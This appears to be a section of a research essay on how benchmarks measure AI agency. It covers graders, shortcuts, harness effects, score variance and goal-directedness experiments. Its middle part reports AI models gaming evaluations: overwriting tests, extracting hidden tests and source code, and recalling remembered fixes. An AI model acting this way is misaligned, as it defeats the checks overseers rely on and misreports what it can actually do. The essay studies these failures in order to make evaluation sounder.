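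Hₜ = (Hₜ₋₁ ∪ requirements added) \ requirements cancelled.

One score measures whether the agent meets the new requirements, and another measures whether it still meets the old ones. An agent that moves everything indoors because of rain but forgets the traveller's budget would score well on the first and badly on the second.

The table shows how nine benchmarks cover six components of agency, taken from definitions by Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Everitt and colleagues. "Separate" means that the benchmark has a score or a group of tasks for that component. "Needed" means that success usually depends on the component, but its effect on the score can't be separated from that of other abilities. The labels are judgments about task design, and some are open to dispute.

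| Benchmark | Gathering information | Planning | Acting under disturbance | Persistence | Adapting to a changed goal | Choosing or refusing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | – | Separate | Separate, but the prompt reports the change | – | Rewording only | – |
| TravelPlanner | Needed | Separate | – | Needed | – | – |
| Trip+ | Needed | Separate | Separate | Needed | Separate | Impossible requests |
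| BALROG | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | – |
| GAIA | Needed | Needed | – | Needed | – | – |
| OSWorld | Needed | Needed | – | Needed | – | Impossible requests |
| Tau-bench | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | In some tasks | Requests against policy |
| Terminal-Bench | Needed | Needed | – | Needed | – | – |

The tasks cover information gathering and planning well, but they cover disturbance less consistently than their designers' descriptions suggest. For example, Xie and colleagues describe missing flights as a test of adaptability, but their database never changes, so an agent that searches before it plans will find that there is no flight.

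Persistence is a factor in almost every benchmark, but none of them measures it separately. An agent that fails a Terminal-Bench task gets the same score whether it gave up after a minute or worked until time ran out on a task it could never have done. TravelPlanner's 30-step limit makes this worse, because an agent still making progress at step 30 fails just like one repeating the same steps. Anyone who defines agency as a propensity to use one's abilities would want to tell these cases apart.

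The column for changed goals is nearly empty, and a wider search of travel benchmarks also found few tests of them. Of the eleven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compare, five involve several turns with a user, and only Trip+ tests whether the agent takes in new requirements while keeping the old ones. They made this comparison to show what was new about their own work, so other benchmark designers might dispute it.

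Their results also suggest that models can differ in which parts they do well. Gemma-4-31B, one of the smaller of the 18 models they tested, was best at choosing the right kind of response and at meeting new requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at keeping to the old ones. A profile of abilities fits these results better than a single ranking does, though two leaders on one benchmark are weak evidence.

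All three entries in the last column are about refusing. Other travel benchmarks have also started to test refusal. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) introduces TravelBench, which has a separate set of unsolvable requests, and *TREK* (2026) finds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 correctly refuses 97.0% of impossible trips. TravelPlanner can't test refusal, because 20 graduate students made sure that each of its 1,225 requests has at least one solution.

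When an agent notices that no itinerary fits the budget, it is judging feasibility. That is little evidence of whether it would turn down a task it could do, choose between two worthwhile projects, or start something nobody asked for. Tau-bench gets a little closer, since the agent must sometimes refuse a request it could easily carry out, but the rule for refusing is in the agent's instructions. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent must explore to find a hidden goal, but the designers chose that goal in advance.

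Automatic scoring needs a right answer, and fixing the goal is the easiest way to provide one. If a model may choose its own project, somebody has to decide which choices deserve credit, and people who disagree about what agency is will disagree about that too. So the empty cells don't necessarily mean that designers were careless, but a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that a model sets its own goals.

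### What else the tasks demand

Besides leaving things out, the tasks call on skills that have little to do with agency on most definitions:

- *Vision.* A model that misreads a small icon can fail an OSWorld task despite a sensible plan.
- *Game knowledge.* NetHack players have written a great deal of advice, and a model that absorbed it in training has an advantage over one that explores just as well.
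- *Coding skill.* Terminal-Bench rewards knowing the right commands and tools.
- *Long context.* Long games and searches produce more text than some models handle well. Xie and colleagues included a notebook partly so that agents wouldn't run out of room.
- *Output format.* PlanBench counts a reply as wrong if its software can't extract a plan from it.

Designers can check how much other abilities, such as reading a screen, affect a score. For example, they could show a model OSWorld screenshots and ask it only to name the buttons. If it can't, a poor OSWorld score is weak evidence of how it pursues goals. Faulty graders, remembered solutions and the choice of harness can also distort a score.

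Coding skill is arguably part of agency if agency means the capacity to get things done on computers, but not if agency means a propensity to use the abilities one has. Reading small icons is not part of agency under any definition discussed so far.

### How designers support their claims

These problems are common in language model benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024 and found 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. A team of 29 expert reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its designers chose and scored the tasks, and what the designers concluded.

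The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of these definitions, 47.8% were of contested phenomena, which have several possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for construct validity, and the reviewers were fairly generous in that they could accept the designers' suggestion that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to luck.

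The figure for definitions is less reliable than it looks. Two people reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and they agreed only 54% of the time on whether the paper defined its phenomenon. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.073, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether designers had assessed their own benchmark's validity was higher but still modest (0.305). *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a later article for a general audience by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, puts the share of papers without a clear definition at about half, which may reflect a stricter standard for what is clear.

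The review also covers many subjects besides agents, the most common being reasoning, at 18.5%. It excludes tests released after its cut-off, such as ARC-AGI-3, and benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its percentages describe benchmarks across the field, so they don't give the share of *agentic* benchmarks with a given fault.

One finding is directly relevant to whether agency is a trait or a profile. The reviewers classed 61.2% of the phenomena as composite, and their example is a benchmark of "agentic capabilities" that involves recognising intentions, alignment and producing structured output. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately. That is the first of eight recommendations, which in outline are:

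1. Define the phenomenon, state what the benchmark excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that the tasks require, including the output format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, instead of whatever data is handy. At present 27.0% of benchmarks rely at least partly on convenient data.
4. When reusing a dataset, explain its limitations and compare the results with the original.
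5. Check whether test items have leaked into training data, and keep some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of the scores.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether failures come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the choice of tasks and metrics by connecting them to the definition.

Error analysis would be especially useful for measuring agency, since it could separate agents that gave up from those that misread the screen. The advice to define the phenomenon is harder to follow because researchers don't agree on what agency is. A designer can still state one definition, which at least lets others judge the tasks against it.

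### A screening for government use

Rystrøm and colleagues looked specifically at agents, searching for papers that mention language models, benchmarks and agents. They had a language model check which papers introduce a benchmark for agents and which of the researchers' criteria each benchmark meets. Besides the criteria already mentioned, they want a benchmark's tasks to depend on one another, as steps in a process do.

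No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness. One paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither. Only eight process-based benchmarks were specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance and logistics.

Most of these requirements have no bearing on agency. The most relevant is that tasks depend on one another, because Chan and colleagues count decisions that depend on one another over time as a sign of agency. One of the examples, AutoPenBench, tests whether an agent can break into a computer system in five connected stages, where early errors can spoil later stages.

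Unfortunately, the screening is also least reliable at identifying process-based benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human reviewers agreed with one another at 0.63 on whether a benchmark was process-based, but people and the language model agreed at only 0.29. The model put 27.3% of the comparison papers in this category, and people put only 8.8% there. Since the model accepted more papers than people did, the conclusion that no benchmark meets every criterion is probably safe. But the screening can't give a good estimate of how many agent benchmarks involve tasks that depend on one another.

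### Are narrow tasks a problem?

A designer could reply that this criticism is misplaced. Nobody expects a driving test to measure character, and a test of travel planning is legitimate if people treat it as a test of travel planning.

Designers mostly seem to keep their claims this narrow. The reviewers working with Bean and colleagues judged the claims consistent with the benchmark's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18, and they agreed with each other on this question 93% of the time. This check is lenient, though, because a broad definition permits broad claims. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people go on to discuss logical reasoning.

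Two planning benchmarks, PlanBench and Google's Natural Plan, may well also measure different things. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Natural Plan's tasks have more in common with constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that fit all the conditions. Scheduling a meeting, for instance, requires finding a slot that suits everyone but involves no sequence of actions. When they connected GPT-5.4 to a conventional planner, its scores on four PlanBench task sets rose from 7–49% to 90–100%, but its Natural Plan scores hardly changed. They attribute the small change partly to the base models already being near the top of Natural Plan, although GPT-5.4's 5% on trip planning doesn't fit that explanation.

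On the same PlanBench task sets, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97% and 99% without any help. Claims that language models can or can't plan are therefore incomplete unless they specify the model and the type of problem. Corrêa and colleagues write that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". They also explain that they accepted any valid plan, and that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

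Travel planning shows how broad claims about agents hold up over time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues reported that GPT-4 passed 0.6% of TravelPlanner's tasks, and concluded that language agents couldn't yet handle such complex planning. By late 2025, *TriFlow* had reported 91.1% on TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks for a system that uses GPT-4o in separate retrieval, planning and checking stages, with up to eight rounds of revision. In July 2026, the much newer GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for only 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips in *TREK*. Its plans were factually accurate for 94.9% of the trips but met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs for only 50.7%.

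The travel-planning scores are compatible if each is read narrowly, as a description of how a particular system did on a particular set of constraints. If each score measured the ability to plan travel, agents would have gone from hopeless to nearly perfect and then fallen back to about half.

So the reply works for claims about travel, customer service or terminal work. It doesn't support calling a model "highly agentic" because of its scores and expecting it to act on its own initiative. Testing even a narrower version of that claim would require tasks in which a model can choose what to do, and none of the nine benchmarks has any.

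## How the score comes about: graders, shortcuts and harnesses

In tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. The customers in these tasks ask for something that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the policy and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that sends an empty reply has the same effect on the database, so the grader passes both. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the do-nothing agent outscored one built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

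The grader reads the final state correctly here, but very different processes lead to the same state, and only some of them require agency. Messick wanted evidence that test-takers use the processes the theory describes, and a final state can't provide that.

### Two conditions for a sound test

Zhu and colleagues put together an Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. It is organised around two conditions:

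- *Task validity.* An agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
- *Outcome validity.* The grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.

Each condition can fail in two directions. A task may have a shortcut, or it may be impossible even for an able agent. A grader may pass bad work or reject good work. The checklist turned up examples of most of these:

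- *SWE-Lancer* sets freelance programming jobs. It keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent can list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. By replacing every test with the statement that 1 equals 1, it could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
- *KernelBench* asks for fast programs for graphics chips. Its tests vary the numbers that a program receives but not the shape or memory layout of the data, so programs that would fail on other layouts still pass. This overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
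- *WebArena* sets tasks on mock websites. It accepts a reply that contains the right words among irrelevant ones, and where the right answer is "N/A" its judge, itself a language model, accepts an empty reply. These faults add between 1.4% and 5.2% to scores.
- *OSWorld*, the desktop benchmark, relies partly on live websites. Their owners had changed them since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser and lowered one leading agent's score on that part by 28 points.
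- *CVE-Bench* tests whether agents can break into web applications. It counted one kind of attack as successful if a "sleep" command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never carried the command out. That overstated performance by 32.5%.

The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that any ranked agent did so. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures, by contrast, come from re-examining the work of real systems. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed in detail, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with how they reported results. They chose popular benchmarks that covered a range of abilities, so the counts are weak evidence about less-used ones.

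The task validity condition is hard to apply to agency. A tester can check whether an agent knows the rules for airline tickets without using tau-bench, but to check whether only agents with agency can solve a task, the tester would already need some other measure of agency. The condition also assumes that ability is enough for success, whereas a test of propensity has to allow for able agents that stop trying. Satisfying the whole checklist therefore removes some bad evidence but doesn't establish what the remaining successes measure.

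Some of the checks take little effort. Zhu and colleagues recommend running an automatic solver that has the answers and so should always pass. They also suggest looking for odd patterns, such as agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks, since these may point to a shortcut.

### Broken tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how faulty graders and training data interact. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released this set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

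OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the full set. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the full set, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble solving. The audit also wasn't designed to find tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those.

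The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so an agent that fixes the problem correctly but picks another name fails.

An agent that remembers the original fix has no such difficulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter was added to the software in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its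 identification number. Passing a task like the "edit_only" one therefore depends on remembering the fix, and a capable agent that works only from the description fails.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, which both percentages count as sound.

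The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second, so the leading models must have passed a fair number of broken tasks. Some of these have lenient tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which isn't enough to explain the whole difference, so models also passed some tasks with overly strict tests or poor instructions. They may have guessed the unstated requirements or known them already. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

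OpenAI competes on both leaderboards, so its audits call for some caution, although it had promoted both of the benchmarks it criticised. Neither audit examines whether the software's maintainers could use the patches that pass.

### Is cheating less agency or more?

Looking up the answer in a project's history takes some resourcefulness. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had to decide how to score such shortcuts when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It considers a model to be cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information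 about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The estimate of the time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these runs:

| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no exploit. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

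Everitt and colleagues' definition concerns the pursuit of a given goal, so whether a model that cheats has less agency or more depends on what the goal was. If the goal was to get a pass, extracting the answer was an efficient way to pursue it, but if the goal was to write a working program within the rules, the model abandoned it. Chan and colleagues would presumably see more agency in either case, since nobody told the model how to find the tests.

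The causal test from Kenton and colleagues suggests a way to find out which goal best explains the model's behavior. A tester could leave the exploit in place but tell the model that a person will judge the program by using it, so the hidden tests no longer matter. If the model then stops looking for the tests, it was probably after the grade, but if it keeps extracting answers that no longer help, its behavior is closer to a habit. METR hasn't reported such an experiment, but it believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so a cheating rate shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

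It seems best to report separately how often the model succeeds by permitted means and how often it cheats. Someone who wants to know what the model will do unsupervised might well care more about the cheating rate. A single time horizon combines the two, and in this case it can be anything from a long working day to several weeks of work.

### Planning problems in disguise

Besides remembering a particular answer, a model may recognise a type of puzzle and reproduce the usual kind of solution. PlanBench tests for this with Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions and relations in its block-stacking problems and changes nothing else. Any plan that solved the original still works once its names are translated. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, and a model that works through the consequences of each action should not need the familiar words.

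For several years, until September 2024, models barely managed a few percent on the disguised block problems, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, was the first to do much better. The same paper reports that it solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. With random names it solved 37.3%, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). At that point it was reasonable to think that much of the success on ordinary block problems came from their familiar wording.

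Later models have mostly closed the gap. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their 360 new and much larger planning tasks with random strings:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Recognising the disguised domains does not seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains, for example by identifying a puzzle about pushing boxes from its structure alone, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, it lost seven in each group, going from 104 to 97 solved tasks in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. *Analysis of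 Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise found that Gemini 3 Pro kept up its performance on disguised problems, and that its plans were close to the shortest possible.

A drop in the score doesn't prove recall, though, since people would surely also find block-stacking harder if the actions were called "xq7" and "bv2". Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 block problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 27 with the ordinary names and 16 with all of them replaced. It attempted every problem, and the extra failures were actions that broke the rules of the puzzle or were written incorrectly. A model can plan well and still write a random name incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for longer on disguised tasks, and sometimes hit its output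 limit.

So the test is most informative when a model passes it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 solved tasks are good evidence that it can plan without relying on familiar words. But PlanBench-style problems require a whole plan in one reply, so they test only one component of agency and not how a model acts when things go wrong.

### The same model in another harness

On ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the context window.

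The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, but only 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A person in the Standard harness would be like a player who forgets their train of thought after every move and has to rely on a notebook, so their score would partly measure how well they take notes. Is note-taking part of agency? ARC Prize thinks that a future general AI should be able to cope with these conditions, and it values having one interface for every company's models. OpenAI can reply that its customers use the model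 with its memory intact. It had made a similar case for GPT-5.6 Sol in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after retained reasoning and condensed histories tripled that model's scores.

Either harness gives a legitimate result, but scores from one shouldn't be compared with scores from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixed the two. TNW's own launch coverage had included the same comparison. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the comparison credited it with a large gain that came from the harness.

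ARC-AGI-3 compares two harnesses. To separate the contributions of model and harness, one needs to run several models in several harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) did this with three models and all four of tau-bench's own harnesses:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 66.7% |
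| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% |

Each score comes from one attempt at 15 shopping tasks, so GPT-4o's highest and lowest scores differ by only four tasks. The same harness came last for all three models, which would happen about one time in 16 if harnesses made no difference and the results were independent. This is weak evidence that the harness matters. The gap between the two Claude models also tripled in one harness, so the harness may affect some models more than others.

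*Harness-Bench* (2026) measures that kind of dependence on a larger scale, with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. For each pairing it calculates

residual = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average.

Suppose a model averages 60 points across all harnesses, a harness averages 55 across all models, and the overall average is 52. If the two effects add up, the pairing should score 60 + 55 − 52 = 63. Kimi K3 in the Claude Code harness scored 6.95 points below the expected score calculated this way, a larger gap than many of those between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. But these differences from the expected score depend on which models are in the comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash did 4.62 points better than expected in the Goose harness, but only 1.92 points better with one other model excluded from the calculation.

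Effects of this size can change which model ranks first when the harness changes, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports such reversals within single benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) concludes that a score depends on both the model and the harness, and that people wrongly treat it as a property of the model when they compare scores across papers. It cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points for the same model in different harnesses on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

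However, there is evidence that models usually affect scores more than harnesses do. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But its equation has one number for each model and one for each harness, with no term for how well they suit each other, so it can't detect the pairings that *Harness-Bench* found. Leaving out the weakest models would also shrink the ratio.

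*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) finds, across eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses, that rankings stay stable when the harness changes but absolute scores don't. It tests whether a subset of the tasks ranks agents as the full benchmark does, including agents in a harness that wasn't used to choose the subset. The best selection method put 90% of pairs in the same order. Using a subset saves money, but the agreement is higher because the subset is part of the full benchmark. The finding is also easy to over-read, because it doesn't show that a model which beats another in one harness also beats it in a different one.

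These results partly support the prediction that the ranking of models stays the same when the harness changes. The ranking should hold for models that are far apart but often change for close competitors, which are the ones people tend to argue about. Using the same harness for a whole battery of tests can also make the scores agree for reasons unrelated to agency, a problem known as method variance.

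### The same agent on another day

Language models choose their words partly at random, and one different command early on can change the course of a long task. Yet Ndzomga notes that most results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers many of the best-known benchmarks, come from a single attempt at each task. Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses five attempts per task. Repeated attempts are uncommon mostly because they are expensive. One run of an agent through 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs a median of $163, and the most expensive GAIA run cost $2,829.

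Imagine two agents that both score 60% on a 50-task benchmark. One always solves the same 30 tasks and never the other 20. The other has a 60% chance on every task. The first agent will score 60% every time. The second agent's score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points, so a second run could easily give 53% or 67%. With five attempts at each task, this falls to about three points. The two agents would also behave very differently at work. The second one would succeed in all five attempts on only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of tasks, against 60% for the first. A single run can't tell them apart.

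Some surprising results may just be this sort of variation. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of 45 block problems with ordinary names and 39 with random ones. There is no obvious reason why random names would make a problem easier, so it seems much more likely that a few tasks could have gone either way.

The remedy is to run each pairing of model and harness several times and work out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a scheme for medical tasks that divides the variation among the model, the harness, the fit between them, and repeated runs. Without repeated runs, luck and a good fit between model and harness look the same in the data. A large share for repeated runs would be a problem for the claim that agency is a stable trait, since it would mean that much of the difference between two scores disappears when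 the test is run again.

### What transcripts add

A transcript records what the agent did and wrote. OpenAI found the remembered "edit_only" parameter in one, and a transcript can also show a model looking up the answer or giving up early. Transcripts are good for finding particular shortcuts, but a clean one doesn't prove there was none, since a model may not write down what it remembers. It is harder to use transcripts to measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal.

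Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, tried something like this with the board game Risk. Four models played 32 games against each other under time limits, and a player won by controlling 65% of the territories. Ekne then searched the plans from 946 turns for language about this final goal:

| Model | Games won | Plans that mention the endgame |
|---|---|---|
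| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 1.4% |

Gemini also mentioned the goal more often as it got closer to winning, from 39.8% of plans when it held fewer than ten territories to 100% when it held twenty or more. Across all players, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns with such language and 4.1 on turns without it. These figures don't establish that Gemini won because it focused on the goal.

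There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion. Nearly all the turns with endgame language were Gemini's, so comparing 5.2 with 4.1 largely compares Gemini with the other models, and anything else that made Gemini a better player would produce the same gap. The other three models don't fit the pattern, since GPT-5.1 mentioned the endgame least and came second. The plans are also only the visible text, and a model may restate its instructions as a matter of style or pursue a goal through reasoning it doesn't display. Ekne acknowledges that the analysis is observational and doesn't show that the language causes better play.

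A second experiment strengthens this doubt. Ekne had four models write the plans but used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, to carry out all the moves. If Gemini had been winning because of its plans, it should have kept much of its lead. Instead, Claude won 10 of the 32 games, Gemini and GPT-5.5 won 8 each, and Kimi won 6, which is about what one would expect from equally good planners. GPT-5.5 had replaced GPT-5.1, however, 32 games are too few to rule out moderate differences, and Gemini 3 Flash may not have followed the plans closely. Still, the result suggests that Gemini's advantage came largely from how it carried out its turns. In the original games, it made six or more conquests on 38.7% of its turns, while the other models did so on 23.4% to 28.9%.

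A model's conquests are better evidence that it is pursuing a goal than its statements about winning, but they also depend on skill. Testers could check for the goal more directly by changing the rules so that a player wins by holding one particular continent, and seeing whether the model's attacks change along with its plans.

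## Experiments that separate trying from ability

A low benchmark score can come from a lack of ability or from a failure to use it, and a test of agency as a propensity has to tell these apart. Everitt and colleagues estimate how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully, and compare its actual result with that estimate:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

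The return is the average score on the task. The random return is what an agent would average by choosing actions at random, and the full-use return is what the model would average if it applied all its relevant abilities. A result of 1 means the model fully used those abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 means the tester underestimated what the model could do.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random give a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and someone who knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. This model measures a little inaccurately, so it could reach 17.2 cm at best, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is

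(16.5 − 15.0) / (17.2 − 15.0) = 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68.

A clumsier model that could reach only 16.2 cm, and does reach it, would score 1.0 with lower towers.

### Estimating what a model could do

The 17.2 in this example is hard to obtain because nobody can observe what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the parts of a task separately and then simulating the whole task.

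Their experiments take place in a text version of Blocksworld, where the model types one command at a time. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging several readings reduces the typical error, which for an 8 cm block falls from 0.8 cm with one reading to 0.4 cm with four.

For the two-block tower, the calculation goes as follows:

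1. Ask the model, as a task of its own, to estimate the height of a single block. Do this many times and record the errors.
2. Take the true block heights from one of the model's tower-building runs, and add to each an error drawn from step 1.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 (10,000 times in the experiments) and average the results to get the full-use return.

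Three more tasks work in a similar way:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible, and state the answer | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Also build the two towers | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
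| Combined | Also measure the blocks first | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, each command has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of containing an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask with 30 random seeds and with three, four and five blocks.

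### What the block experiments found

Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of the models then failed to pick the right blocks, so measuring less wasn't sensible. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking them.

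Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall a little short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap could be chance. On Plan and Execute, both scored very high on goal-directedness even though neither did the task perfectly. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The measure therefore doesn't just reproduce the ranking by performance.

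The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also compared this order with two simpler measures of persistence, which don't require an estimate of ability:

- *Rebuilding a fallen tower.* The model has to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can give up or start again. The height it went on to achieve matched the goal-directedness order, except for the Gemini models.
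- *Measuring a single block.* Each further reading adds less information, so the number of readings shows how long a model continues for a shrinking benefit. The median number matched the order, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

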